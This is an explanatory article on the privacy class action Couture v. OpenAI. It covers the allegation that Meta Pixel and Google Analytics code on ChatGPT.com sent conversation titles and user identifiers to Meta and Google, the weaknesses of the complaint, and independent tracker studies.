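# Couture v. OpenAI: the class action over ChatGPT data allegedly sent to Meta and Google

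## What is the lawsuit, and who is suing whom?

*Couture v. OpenAI Global, LLC* is a privacy lawsuit against OpenAI, which runs the chatbot ChatGPT. Amargo Couture, who lives in San Diego, alleges that OpenAI built tracking code from Meta and Google into ChatGPT.com, and that the code sent both companies the topics of users' conversations and data identifying them, without the users' consent. Her law firm, Bursor & Fisher, filed the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 13 May 2026 in the federal court for the Southern District of California, under the number 3:26-cv-03000. Couture wants to sue on behalf of herself and millions of other users. No court has yet decided whether her allegations are true. MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google* reported that OpenAI had not responded to a request for comment.

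Couture tells the court that she visited ChatGPT.com throughout 2025 and 2026 and typed in queries about her health, her finances and other private matters, though her lawyers quote none of them. She has had Facebook and Google accounts for several years and uses both in the same browser as ChatGPT. Much of her case depends on that shared browser. When someone logs in to Facebook or Google, the site stores cookies, which are small pieces of text that the browser sends back with later requests. Some of these cookies identify the account. Meta might otherwise learn only that somebody had asked ChatGPT about a topic, but Couture argues that such a cookie could let it identify the person who asked.

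*ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026), from the advertising trade news site PPC Land, says Couture was logged in to both her Google and Facebook accounts while she used ChatGPT. Her lawyers write that she was "routinely logged into" her Google account, but say only that she routinely opened Facebook in the same browser.

### One defendant, two recipients

The only defendant is OpenAI Global, LLC, a Delaware company with its main office in San Francisco. Couture is not suing Meta, which owns Facebook, or Google, although she accuses both of secretly intercepting what users typed. In the complaint, she calls them the "Third Parties" that received the data.

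This limits what Couture can win. A judge who agreed with her could order OpenAI to pay damages and change its website. That order would not by itself make Meta or Google delete the user data she alleges they still hold.

The absence of Meta and Google as defendants also complicates the question of blame. By Couture's account, the two companies' code started the transmissions and their servers received them. Her lawyers, Bursor & Fisher, therefore stress that OpenAI chose to put the code on its site. They rely on the part of the federal statute that covers anyone who "procures" another person to intercept a communication, and on the part of the California statute that covers anyone who aids an eavesdropper. They also accuse OpenAI of intercepting the communications itself. The aiding theory works only if Meta and Google did something unlawful for OpenAI to aid, so the lawyers list whether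 the two companies are "third-party eavesdroppers" among the questions common to all users. The court would have to answer that question without either company in the case to defend itself.

OpenAI knows how it configured the code, but Meta and Google know what they did with any data they received. Neither company is a party to the lawsuit, so Couture's lawyers would have to demand those records from outsiders. The lawyers already expect to need the records, which they write would help establish which users belong to the class.

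### How a case like this proceeds

A complaint is the document that opens a civil lawsuit. In it the plaintiff gives her version of events, names the laws she thinks the defendant broke and asks for a remedy. She does not have to prove anything at this stage. Couture's complaint begins with the standard statement that she alleges the facts about herself from personal knowledge and everything else on "information and belief", which here means her lawyers' investigation.

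Couture's lawsuit is a proposed class action, in which one person sues for a large group with the same grievance. This makes sense when each person's claim is too small to be worth a lawyer's time. A judge must first approve, or certify, the group. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, Couture would have to show, among other things, that her claim is typical of other users' claims and that the questions they share outweigh the individual ones. Couture is the only plaintiff for now. No judge has certified a class in this case, so other ChatGPT users have nothing to join.

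Defendants usually try to end a case well before certification by filing a motion to dismiss. The defendant argues that even if every fact alleged in the complaint is true, those facts do not support a valid legal claim. The judge hears no witnesses and does not decide whether the events happened. If the motion fails, the case moves on to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and data, and the dispute over the facts begins. If the motion succeeds, the judge often lets the plaintiff revise the complaint and file it again.

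In the latest reported step, OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff on 19 August 2026 to dismiss Couture's amended complaint, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). No ruling has been reported since. Couture had amended the complaint after OpenAI first moved to dismiss it and before Huff ruled on that motion, according to the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026). The counts, class definitions and sums of money in the amended complaint may therefore differ from those in the original.

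### What Couture claims and what she wants

The original complaint has four counts. A count is a separate legal claim, which can succeed or fail without the others.

| Count | Law | Accusation | On whose behalf | Damages fixed by statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), the federal wiretap law | OpenAI intercepted users' communications or procured others to do so | Nationwide class | $10,000, or $100 a day, for each violation |
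| II | California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), section 631 | OpenAI helped Meta and Google to read messages in transit | California subclass | $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual loss if that is more |
| III | CIPA, section 632 | Meta and Google recorded or eavesdropped on confidential communications through code on OpenAI's site | California subclass | Same as count II |
| IV | California's constitution and common law | OpenAI invaded users' privacy | Nationwide class | None |

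Both CIPA sections require the consent of everyone in the conversation. Section 631 covers reading a message in transit, and section 632 covers recording or listening in on a communication that someone reasonably expects to stay confidential. Count IV combines a right in the state constitution with "intrusion upon seclusion", a claim that judges developed, which covers highly offensive invasions of privacy.

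Parts of the complaint read as if the lawyers had adapted it from a suit against a hospital or a pharmacy. Count III opens with a reference to California's law on the confidentiality of medical information, which is not one of the laws Couture sues under. In count IV, the lawyers argue that the invasion was serious because it "related to patients' private communications", but OpenAI's users are not its patients. The mistaken citation does little harm, but the reference to patients is part of the lawyers' explanation of why the alleged conduct was bad enough to count as an invasion of privacy.

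The statutory damages in the table's last column explain much of why these statutes appeal to plaintiffs. These are sums fixed by law, which a court can award without proof of financial loss. Bursor & Fisher quote the line in CIPA saying that a plaintiff need not have suffered actual damage. Few users could put a dollar figure on the harm of Meta learning what they had asked a chatbot. Couture also asks for an injunction (an order to stop the conduct), actual and punitive damages, her lawyers' fees and a jury trial. She names no total, but the complaint puts the class's combined claims above $5 million. Federal courts accept large class actions over that threshold, including those brought under California privacy law, if at least one class member and one defendant come from different states.

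Her lawyers describe the group in two different ways. They begin with all United States residents who have entered queries into ChatGPT.com, and PPC Land reported the class as one of US residents. Their later, formal definition covers "all persons" whose personally identifiable information and ChatGPT communications went to third parties because they used the website, during a "class period" for which the lawyers give no dates. This definition doesn't require US residence or limit the third parties to Meta and Google, but it is narrower in that the person's data must actually have been sent. It would seem to exclude someone who used only the phone app, and it might exclude someone whose browser blocked the trackers.

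The California subclass consists of California residents who used the site while in the state. Only they would share in the two CIPA counts. Couture brings count IV, which relies on California's constitution, for the whole class, but her lawyers do not explain why a user in Ohio, for example, could rely on it. They estimate the class at "millions of individuals" and reserve the right to change the definitions of both groups before asking for certification. Both groups exclude OpenAI's staff, the lawyers' employees, and the judge, her family, and her staff.

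### The suits that came before

A similar lawsuit against an AI company preceded Couture's. On 31 March 2026, a man using the name John Doe sued Meta, Google and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. PPC Land (2026) followed the case through its court filings. Judge Vince Chhabria refused on 3 April to let the plaintiff stay anonymous, and the case became *Noel v. Perplexity AI*. David Noel alleged that Perplexity's trackers had sent Meta and Google complete and partial transcripts of his conversations, and had done the same to people using the service's Incognito mode. He had used Perplexity for legal and financial advice, according to a summary by Madeline Batt of the Tech Justice Law Project, quoted in Futurism's *Privacy Who?*.

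Noel withdrew the suit on 1 May "without prejudice", which means he may sue again. He did not need the judge's permission because no defendant had yet answered the complaint. Kayne McGladrey, a cybersecurity commentator quoted by PPC Land, thought the move was tactical and suggested that Noel's lawyers needed to sharpen their legal theory. The part of the notice that PPC Land quotes gives the procedural ground, but not his reason for withdrawing.

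The Perplexity case rests on nearly the same legal theories as Couture's, and PPC Land called it "structurally identical" in its report on Couture's suit. But Noel, the Perplexity plaintiff, sued the alleged recipients of the data as well as the chatbot company. He alleged that they had received whole transcripts, while Couture's allegations centre on the topics of conversations. Noel's lawyers also came from a different firm, Ahmad, Zavitsanos & Mensing of Houston.

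A more similar case is an earlier suit against OpenAI itself. Saje Lim, a California resident, sued on 5 May 2026, eight days before Couture and also in the Northern District. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) described it as one of the first federal suits over the disclosure of what people type into AI chatbots. Top Class Actions (2026), a website that reports on such suits, lists Lim's lawyers as Philip Fraietta, Max Roberts and Joshua Wilner of Bursor & Fisher, the same three who represent Couture. By its account, Lim's case also has the same defendant, relies on the same federal and California laws, and has a nationwide class with a California subclass. The sentences it quotes from Lim's complaint reappear almost word for word in Couture's.

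Lim withdrew the case without prejudice on 13 May, the day Couture filed hers. The date comes from *ChatGPT, Adtech, and the Legal Meaning of a Private Query*, a newsletter essay from p4sc4l. The essay cites the docket, but its byline is ChatGPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, so it deserves some caution. It lists several possible motives for the withdrawal, from settlement to pleading strategy, but offers no evidence for any of them. On 14 May, Top Class Actions was still presenting Lim's suit as a new case.

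Lim's case ended and Couture, a different plaintiff, filed a new one in the Southern District; the earlier case was not transferred. No published account explains the change of court or Lim's withdrawal, and a plaintiff who withdraws this early does not have to give a reason. Couture's lawyers say her case belongs in the Southern District because she lives there and, they allege, a substantial part of the events took place there. If Lim's allegations are true, Lim would belong to the class that Couture hopes to represent.

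## How do Meta Pixel and Google Analytics collect data?

Website owners install Meta Pixel to target and measure their ads on Facebook and Instagram. They install Google Analytics to count visits and see which pages people use, and they can connect it to Google's advertising products. Both tools rely on the visitor's browser to report the visit.

### How one page produces two requests

1. A visitor clicks a link, and the browser asks the website's server for the page. Engineers call this message a GET request.
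2. The server returns the page's code, which includes a short script from Meta or Google if the owner has installed one.
3. The browser runs the script, which downloads a larger library of functions from the tracking company.
4. The library makes the browser send a second request, this time to Meta or Google. It contains the page's address, the name of an event (such as opening a page or buying something) and identifiers for the visitor.

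According to Meta's *Get Started* guide for developers, the standard Pixel code reports a PageView event every time it loads, with no further work by the site owner. Visitors to the page don't see this happen.

The code makes the browser compose a new message to Meta. The browser doesn't forward everything that passed between the visitor and the site, and how much the new message repeats depends on what the code puts into it. Couture's lawyers, Bursor & Fisher, describe this loosely when they write that the code makes the browser "duplicate the communication" with the website.

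According to Meta's developer documentation (Meta, 2023), the Pixel can collect data including the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the page's address, the page the visitor came from, and the labels of any buttons clicked. From forms, it collects field names, such as "email" or "quantity". Meta says it does not capture what people type into those fields unless the website's owner chooses to include it.

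So text that someone types into a box should not normally reach Meta directly, but it can reach Meta indirectly if the site copies it into something the Pixel reports, such as the page's address or metadata. Metadata is a description that the site's owner writes for other software to read, and it often includes the page's title. The Pixel sends it automatically unless the owner switches this off, according to Meta's *Advanced* (2026) guide. Couture's allegations about ChatGPT concern this indirect route, through the title on the browser tab.

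### Meta's cookies

A browser returns a cookie only to the domain that set it. If a clinic's page makes the browser contact facebook.com, the browser can attach Facebook's cookies to that request, even though the visitor never left the clinic's site. Facebook's cookies are third-party cookies here because they belong to a site other than the one the visitor is viewing. A cookie from the clinic's own domain is a first-party cookie.

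Modern browsers don't send cookies with such cross-site requests unless the company that set them has marked them for cross-site use. Dimova, Franken and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking the Evolution of Cookie-based Tracking on Facebook*, found that Meta had marked all the identifying Facebook cookies they observed this way. They compared four sets of measurements made in Belgium between 2015 and 2022. The first three rows of this table give their findings for 2022, and the last is based on Meta's documentation.

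| Cookie | What it holds | Logged in to Facebook | Logged out | No account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_user | The account's Facebook ID | Sent | Deleted at logout | Never set |
| fr | An advertising identifier | Sent if the user accepted optional cookies | Deleted at logout | Not set |
| datr and sb | Random strings that identify the browser | Sent | Sent | Sent if the person had visited Facebook and accepted cookies |
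| _fbp | A random number for the browser on one website | Available to the Pixel | Available to the Pixel | Available to the Pixel |

The most revealing of these cookies is c_user. Bursor & Fisher say that it contains an unencrypted Facebook ID and that anyone with that ID can look up the person's profile.

The _fbp cookie works differently because it belongs to the website, not to Facebook. Meta's *ClickID and the fbp and fbc Parameters* (2026) gives the example fb.1.1596403881668.1116446470, in which the long middle number is when the cookie was created, in milliseconds, and the last number is random. Meta cannot read this cookie when the visitor is on another site, but the Pixel can read it on the site that set it and include it in its report to Meta. The number doesn't name anyone, but if the same request also carries c_user, Meta can connect the two.

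Bursor & Fisher's account of these cookies is partly out of date. Citing a 2012 audit by an Irish regulator, the firm says that a recently logged-out browser still sends fr, which contains an encrypted Facebook ID. Dimova and colleagues saw fr survive logout up to 2018, but by 2022 Facebook was deleting it at logout. The firm also cites a 2019 blog post to say that c_user lasts 90 days, whereas Meta's *Cookies and other storage technologies* (2022) gives 365 days.

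The mistake about c_user probably makes their case look weaker than it is. The mistake about fr could matter more, because they never say outright that Couture was logged in to Facebook when she used ChatGPT. If she had logged out, and Facebook treats American browsers as it treated Belgian ones, her browser would not have sent her Facebook ID with the request. Meta could still have received datr and sb, which Dimova and colleagues consider enough to track a logged-out user from site to site. The Belgian results may not apply in the United States, because European law requires consent for tracking cookies and Facebook has adjusted its behaviour by country before.

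### An invented example

Suppose a clinic has installed Meta Pixel, and someone logged in to Facebook opens its page about migraine appointments. The clinic and the values below are invented, and a real request would contain more fields.

| Part of the request | Invented value | What Meta can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| id | 12345 | Which Pixel, and so which website owner, the report comes from |
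| ev | PageView | The visitor opened a page |
| dl | clinic.example/appointments/migraine | The full address of the page |
| cd[content_name] | Migraine consultation | A description that the clinic chose to add |
| fbp | fb.1.1780000000000.1234567890 | Which browser this is, on the clinic's site |
| c_user cookie | 100000000000001 | Which Facebook account the browser is logged in to |
| datr cookie | A random string | Which browser this is, across many sites |
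| IP address | 203.0.113.7 | The visitor's connection and rough location |

The request links a Facebook account to a medical topic, though it doesn't show that the account holder has migraines. The person might be booking for a child. Without the c_user cookie, Meta would learn that a certain browser had opened the page, but would need another way to identify the user. If the request included the cookie but left out the page address and description, Meta would know who had visited the clinic's site but not what they were looking for.

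The equivalent Google Analytics request would also contain the page's address, its title and the name of the event, but its usual visitor identifier reveals less than a Facebook ID.

### Google's identifiers

That identifier is the client ID, a random number that Google Analytics stores in a first-party cookie named _ga. It distinguishes one browser from another on a single website, so a clinic and a shoe shop would normally give the same browser different numbers. It doesn't depend on having a Google account. Google's *[GA4] Cookie usage on websites* gives it a default life of two years, but if the visitor doesn't return, Safari limits it to seven days and Chrome to 400. (GA4 is the current version of Google Analytics.)

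A website with user accounts can add a User-ID, an identifier that the site's owner creates, usually assigns at login, and sends to Google with each event. It lets Analytics recognise the same customer on a phone and a laptop. The owner can look up whose it is, but the identifier alone does not give Google the customer's name.

A visit is easier to connect to a Google account when the browser also sends one of Google's account cookies. Bursor & Fisher write that one of these, Secure-3PSID, contains the user's Google profile ID. Google's list of Analytics cookies doesn't include it. As with Facebook's cookies, the browser sends it only to the domain that set it, so whether Google receives it depends on which Google address the script contacts. If someone has signed out or has no Google account, their browser shouldn't have an account cookie to send, but _ga still works.

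The website owner can also turn on Google Signals. When Couture sued, Google described Signals as data about visits that it links to a person's Google account if the person is signed in and has agreed to personalised ads. Bursor & Fisher's quotation from that description ends before the part about personalised ads, and they don't say whether Couture had them switched on. If she had not, Signals should not have linked her visits to her account.

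Until June 2026, both the Signals setting and Consent Mode, Google's system for passing on a visitor's privacy choices, controlled whether Analytics collected Google's advertising cookies and identifiers. On 15 June, a month after Couture filed her complaint, Google made Consent Mode the only control. A test of a website today might therefore give a different result from one in 2025, even if the owner has changed nothing.

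Another part of the complaint was already out of date when Couture filed it. Her lawyers list "user-provided data", such as email addresses, among the identifiers that Analytics uses to tell visitors apart in its reports. PPC Land reported that Google had stopped using the data for this in November 2025. Google still uses it to connect purchases with ads and to build advertising audiences.

### How companies match hashed email addresses

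An email address can identify someone for longer than most cookies because people keep the same address for years and give it to many companies. To avoid sending the address itself, a company can hash it, which means using a formula that always turns the same address into the same string of characters.

Suppose a shop's customer uses the email address test@example.com for both the shop and a Google account. The shop hashes the address with SHA-256, the formula Google requires, which turns it into a 64-character string beginning 973dfe46. The shop sends Google this string instead of the address. Google applies the same formula to its own account holders' addresses, and a match shows Google which of them is the shop's customer. The strings match only if both companies write the address the same way, so Google tells site owners to put addresses into a standard form before hashing them.

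Bursor & Fisher are right that Google can match the hashed addresses it receives to existing profiles, since it doesn't need to reverse the hash of an address it already has on file. But "decrypt" is the wrong word for this, because a hash has no key that would turn it back into an address.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warns companies in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) not to treat hashed data as anonymous. A hash still gives each person a unique signature that companies can follow over time. Someone without a list of addresses can also recover an address by hashing likely guesses until one matches. The FTC cites its case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that it accused of sending hashed email addresses to Facebook. Facebook allegedly used the hashes to learn who was seeking counselling and target ads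 accordingly.

Google's guide to user-provided data is inconsistent about what happens to unmatched data. In one answer, Google says it deletes hashed data that does not match its own. In another, it says it stores both matched and unmatched data for as long as the owner's retention settings allow, either 2 or 14 months.

### What the website owner controls

A website's owner decides whether to install the code and on which pages. Meta recommends adding it to every page where the owner wants to track visitors, and notes that most developers put it in the header that all their pages share. A page about an illness then gets the same tracking as the home page unless someone excludes it.

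The website owner chooses which events the Pixel reports beyond the automatic ones, and can add one line of code to stop it from sending button clicks and page metadata. First-party cookies such as _fbp are on by default. When Meta introduced them, the trade publication Digiday reported that new Pixels would include them unless the advertiser opted out.

Google leaves more of its advertising features off until the website's owner turns them on. The owner has to turn on Google Signals, and can do so region by region. Analytics doesn't process hashed email addresses unless the owner accepts separate terms and turns that feature on, and Google doesn't offer the feature to websites registered as healthcare businesses. Once the feature is on, the owner can select the addresses to send or let Google's code search the pages for text that looks like an email address. If the owner has linked Analytics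 to Google Ads, some of the data can move to Google Ads, where different terms apply.

Google's *Safeguarding your data* states that the company's contracts forbid customers to send personally identifiable information to Analytics. That rule makes the site owner responsible for what the site puts in its page addresses and titles, but it doesn't by itself stop the Analytics code from sending them.

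Owners can also make tracking depend on consent. They can, for example, load the Pixel only after the visitor agrees, so that Meta receives nothing from it before then. With Google's Consent Mode, a visitor who refuses analytics cookies gets no stored client ID, but the site might still send a hashed email address. Google says in its guide that Consent Mode's storage choices apply only to cookies, and that the owner must also get the visitor's consent for hashed contact details.

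### What browsers block

Apple's Safari has blocked third-party cookies by default since 2020. Firefox has kept them in a separate store for each website since 2022, so a tracking company cannot use the same cookie to follow someone across sites. Google planned for years to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, but announced in April 2025 that it would continue to allow them in ordinary windows unless the user turns them off.

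With its default settings, Safari would therefore not send c_user with a request from a clinic's page to Facebook, even if the visitor were logged in. The request could still include the page's address and the _fbp number, which do not depend on third-party cookies, and a hashed email address. Chrome could send c_user as well. Bursor & Fisher do not say which browser Couture used.

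## What does the complaint say ChatGPT sent, and what does it show?

Only 12 of the complaint's 132 paragraphs describe what ChatGPT.com allegedly sent to Meta and Google. Bursor & Fisher use the example of a user who types "Who won the Superbowl in 2005?" into ChatGPT. They write that the information appears as the title of the browser tab. Meta Pixel then allegedly sends it to Meta with the c_user and fr cookies, which can identify the user's Facebook account.

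The complaint includes screenshots of the data leaving the browser, which PPC Land described in its first report on the suit. The request to Meta dates from 18:18:03 Eastern time on 28 April 2026. Besides the two cookies, it contained a field named pmd[title] with the value "Super Bowl 2005 Winner". "Pmd" probably stands for page metadata, which the Pixel sends by default. If so, OpenAI may not have chosen to send Meta the titles of conversations. It could have installed the Pixel with its default settings on a site where the page title describes what the user is asking about.

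### What Google allegedly received

The lawyers allege that when someone creates a ChatGPT account or logs in with an email address, Google receives a hashed version of the address in a field named "em". The browser also allegedly sends Secure-3PSID, one of Google's account cookies. When the user enters a query, they say, Google Analytics receives information about it. According to PPC Land, the screenshot for this claim has a field named "dt", for the document's title, again with the value "Super Bowl 2005 Winner". A later PPC Land report adds that a session ID and the address of the conversation's page were allegedly sent too.

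The cookie appears in a request to Google Ads, not Google Analytics. PPC Land's first report identifies the request as a conversion call, a message sent to Google when someone signs up or buys something, and it is timestamped 44 seconds before the request to Meta. This would explain why Google's list of Analytics cookies doesn't include Secure-3PSID. But it also means Google may have received the account cookie in one request and the title in another. Google could perhaps have connected the two requests through a shared identifier, but the lawyers don't explain how. The later PPC Land report describes a screenshot in which the hashed email and the title appear together, which would make the connection much easier.

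### The query, the title and the answer

A tracker on ChatGPT.com could collect what the user typed, the title ChatGPT gave the conversation, or ChatGPT's answer. The screenshots, as PPC Land describes them, support only the claim about titles.

| Part of the conversation | In the Super Bowl example | In the data sent to Meta and Google? |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of the query | "Who won the Superbowl in 2005?" | Not shown |
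| Title | "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" | Yes, to both |
| ChatGPT's answer | The name of the winning team | Not shown |

The title is ChatGPT's wording of the conversation's topic, not a copy of the user's question. It spells "Super Bowl" as two words, leaves out "who won" and adds "Winner". Bursor & Fisher are therefore imprecise when they write that the information the user typed "becomes the header value" of the browser tab. Their headings more precisely call what OpenAI disclosed "query topics".

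The difference hardly matters in this example, because anyone who reads the title can guess the question. It would matter more to someone who had typed several paragraphs about their debts and marriage. A made-up title such as "Bankruptcy After Divorce" would leave out nearly all the details, but Meta would still learn something the person might not have told their friends.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how revealing ChatGPT's titles are on sensitive subjects, and a question about football doesn't show this. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought ChatGPT probably makes a separate request to a language model to summarise the opening prompt. In comments that PPC Land quoted, he said he didn't know whether OpenAI instructs the model to keep health information out of the title.

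Press reports often blur the distinction between chat titles and the conversations themselves. Republic World's *OpenAI Sued for Allegedly Sharing User Data from ChatGPT With Google, Meta* refers first to "chat topics" and then to sensitive conversations that OpenAI allegedly turned into advertising data. Bloomberg Law reported that the trackers in Saje Lim's earlier suit allegedly transmitted "users' queries". The later PPC Land report correctly explains that titles are summaries, but it also says "live user conversations" were allegedly routed to advertising platforms.

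According to MediaPost, OpenAI argues that its terms and privacy policy warned users that outside companies might receive data about how they used ChatGPT, "including their prompts". This is an argument about what users agreed to, not an admission that OpenAI sent their prompts to Meta or Google.

### Gaps and mistakes in the complaint

The screenshots are fairly strong evidence that one browser sent the title of one conversation to Meta and Google on one day. Couture's claims cover much more. She says she used ChatGPT throughout 2025 and 2026, but her lawyers don't say when OpenAI installed the tracking code, which pages it ran on, or whether it ran for paying subscribers as well as free users. They give no example from 2025. They also give no title from Couture's own conversations, so they don't show that Meta or Google received anything about her health or finances.

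The screenshots may not come from Couture's computer. She lives in San Diego, but their timestamps are in Eastern time. Two of the three Bursor & Fisher offices listed on the complaint are in New York, so the lawyers or someone working for them may have run the test. The screenshots date from a week before Lim sued, and may have been prepared for that case.

Bursor & Fisher write that Meta "immediately views" the information and adds it to datasets for targeting advertisements, and that Google does the same. A record of a browser's outgoing traffic can show what the browser sent, but not whether Meta or Google kept the data, connected it to an account or used it to choose an ad.

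The lawyers also say the transmission to Meta is simultaneous with the user's query. If the Pixel sends a title that ChatGPT generated from the query, there must be at least a short delay. The length of that delay could matter under wiretap laws that protect messages in transit, but the complaint gives no timestamp for the query.

Some passages seem to come from older lawsuits about other websites. Besides the stray reference to patients, the lawyers claim that users have an interest in their "protected health information", a term from American medical privacy law. They say they last visited some of Meta's web pages on 26 December 2023, more than two years before they sued OpenAI. In one paragraph, they call Google's code "The Pixel", which is Meta's product. They write that users did not expect OpenAI to sell their data to "dozens of parties", but they name only two recipients and describe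 no sale. They also make a careless technical mistake when they claim that Google can "decrypt" a hashed email address.

These mistakes don't change the contents of the screenshots, but they suggest that the lawyers took much of their general description from a template. That makes the description weaker evidence about ChatGPT than the captured requests. Couture has since amended her complaint and may have corrected some of the mistakes. The published reports on the amended version focus on OpenAI's consent defence and mention no new technical evidence.

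### Independent tests of ChatGPT

Three research groups have tested ChatGPT.com for trackers. All three found that the site sent some data about conversations to outside companies, but none observed everything that Couture's lawyers allege.

In *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Wang and colleagues tested 20 popular chatbots. Using Chrome, they created a new account on each, entered the prompt "pregnancy test near me", and recorded the browser's traffic until the chatbot finished answering. They then searched the traffic for the prompt, words from it, the conversation's title and the test user's details, including encoded and hashed versions. They found that ChatGPT sent an identifier for the conversation to at least one outside company, but did not find it sending the prompt or title to any.

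They may have stopped recording too early. A test with a single prompt can miss titles that a site generates after its first response, as Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Penny for Your Prompts*. Bekos and colleagues tested 42 chatbot services from the eastern United States between 6 and 20 May 2026. On the general-purpose ones, including ChatGPT, they asked about the weather in a city, asked for a dentist in a new conversation, and then switched between the two conversations. They accepted cookies whenever a site asked.

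In this longer test, ChatGPT sent a conversation title to Meta and the user's email address to Google. Bekos and colleagues did not find it sending the exact prompt to either company. They found far more requests containing conversation titles when they used an account with a Gmail address than with an address from another provider. But they ran only one session with each type of account, and say that confirming the difference would need a separate study.

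The researchers started each session in a clean browser with no stored cookies, so there was no Facebook login and no c_user cookie to send. They counted ChatGPT among the sites that sent the email address and the conversation to different companies, so neither company received both. But Meta wouldn't need an email address to identify someone who was logged in to Facebook in the same browser, as Couture's lawyers allege many users were.

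The third test produced nearly the opposite result for Meta. LeakyLM, a report by A. Girish and colleagues at IMDEA Networks in Madrid, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity with different account types, privacy modes and cookie choices. The institute announced it on 6 May 2026 in *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*. It found that ChatGPT sent the page title and the conversation's address to Google Analytics only for people logged in to free accounts, whether they accepted or rejected cookies. The title was in the dt field, as in Couture's screenshots.

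The LeakyLM researchers did not see ChatGPT contact Meta. The site's security settings allowed browsers to connect to Facebook, TikTok, LinkedIn and other advertising companies, but that doesn't prove that any data went to them. The researchers suggest that the trackers might run only for certain account types, countries or test groups, or that OpenAI's servers might send the data instead of the browser.

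| Test | Date | Sent to Google | Sent to Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursor & Fisher | 28 April 2026 | Title, hashed email, account cookie | Title, Facebook ID |
| Jazlan and colleagues | Published April 2026 | No prompt or title found | No prompt or title found |
| LeakyLM | Published May 2026 | Title, conversation address | Nothing found |
| Bekos and colleagues | 6–20 May 2026 | Email address | Title |

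Independent researchers have seen a title go to Meta, and a title and an email address go to Google, though not all in the same test. This makes the screenshots much more believable. The main allegation without independent support is that Facebook and Google account cookies went with the data, and none of the published tests was designed to check this with a logged-in Facebook user. The results also differ, which is a reason not to assume that ChatGPT sent the same data for everyone. For example, if LeakyLM's finding about free accounts is correct, paying subscribers might have no claim over titles sent to Google.

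Sending a conversation's address exposes less on ChatGPT than on some other services, where anyone who has the address can open the conversation. On ChatGPT, according to LeakyLM, only the user can open it unless they have chosen to share it. The researchers also had no evidence that any tracking company had read conversations. ndurner, in a critique also titled *LeakyLM*, argues that the report is more dramatic than its evidence supports, and that an address could have given a tracker access to a conversation only on Grok and in some cases on Perplexity. That criticism seems fair, but it doesn't apply to the conversation's title, which reveals the topic even if nobody opens the conversation.

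OpenAI has since removed the trackers that Bekos and colleagues observed on ChatGPT. The researchers confirmed this before submitting their paper, but they don't say exactly when or why OpenAI did it. It might have been a response to the lawsuits.

### What happens on other chatbot sites

Other chatbot sites also sent conversation titles to trackers. Bekos and colleagues found that 21 of the 42 services they studied did so, and that nine sent the exact text of prompts. Eight of the 21 were for education, health or law. One of these, AI Lawyer, sent Meta the conversation's title and the user's email address in the same request.

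To find out how this happened, the researchers used a modified browser that records which parts of a page each script reads. ChatGPT had already removed its trackers, so they studied nine other sites. On the five that used Meta Pixel, the Pixel read the page's title and sent it to Meta, as it would on a shop's website. Google Analytics also read the title. The companies hadn't needed to write special code for chatbots, which supports the idea that ChatGPT's titles could have reached Meta through the Pixel's ordinary settings.

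In the same experiment, six of the nine sites sent a title or prompt to a tracker after the user submitted a query, without the user doing anything further. The other three did so only when the user opened an earlier conversation, so a title could reach a tracker long after the user had typed the query. Nobody has published an equivalent test for ChatGPT.

Some services sent much more than titles. Jazlan and colleagues found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent both the user's prompt and parts of the chatbot's answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what visitors did on a page. Bekos and colleagues found that You.com put the user's prompt in the page's address, so trackers that collected the address also received the prompt. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) tested nine AI assistants that work as browser extensions and found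 that some shared prompts with trackers such as Google Analytics.

Two research groups found no full prompts in ChatGPT's traffic to outside companies, using methods that did detect them on other sites. The groups ran only a few sessions, so they can't rule out that some users' prompts were sent. But their results don't support the claim that Meta or Google received whole ChatGPT conversations.

ChatGPT's temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, may have been better protected. Jazlan and colleagues repeated their test in private mode on the services that had one, including ChatGPT. They found no prompts, titles or personal details going to third parties, although ChatGPT still contacted at least one third party.

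### What evidence would settle the question?

The most direct evidence about Couture would be a recording of her browser's traffic while she used ChatGPT. Browsers don't normally keep one, and she can't recreate it now that OpenAI has removed the trackers. Her browsing history and saved conversations could still show when she used the site and what titles ChatGPT gave her conversations. Some evidence about other users is already public, because Bekos and colleagues have published the traffic they recorded on all 42 services. Experts for either side can use it to examine what ChatGPT sent in May 2026.

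OpenAI's records could show when it installed each tracker, on which pages, and for which countries and types of account. They could also show whether anyone at the company knew the trackers were collecting titles. Leaving the Pixel's metadata setting on by default would look different from deciding to build advertising audiences out of conversation topics.

Her lawyers would also need OpenAI's server records, because a browser test can miss data that one company's servers send directly to another's. LeakyLM found settings on Claude's website for forwarding users' activity this way to eleven advertising and analytics services. Jazlan and colleagues saw ChatGPT send its own website data in formats associated with two analytics tools, Datadog and Statsig, but could not see what OpenAI's servers did with it next. Neither study found evidence that OpenAI's servers forwarded conversation titles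 to Meta or Google.

Only Meta's and Google's logs could show what the companies did with the titles they received. The logs might show whether a title reached Couture's account, how long the company kept it, and whether it affected the ads she saw. Some older records may no longer exist. Google says Analytics keeps hashed contact details for at most 14 months, so any it received in early 2025 could have expired unless Google preserved them for the lawsuit.

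## Did users agree to the sharing?

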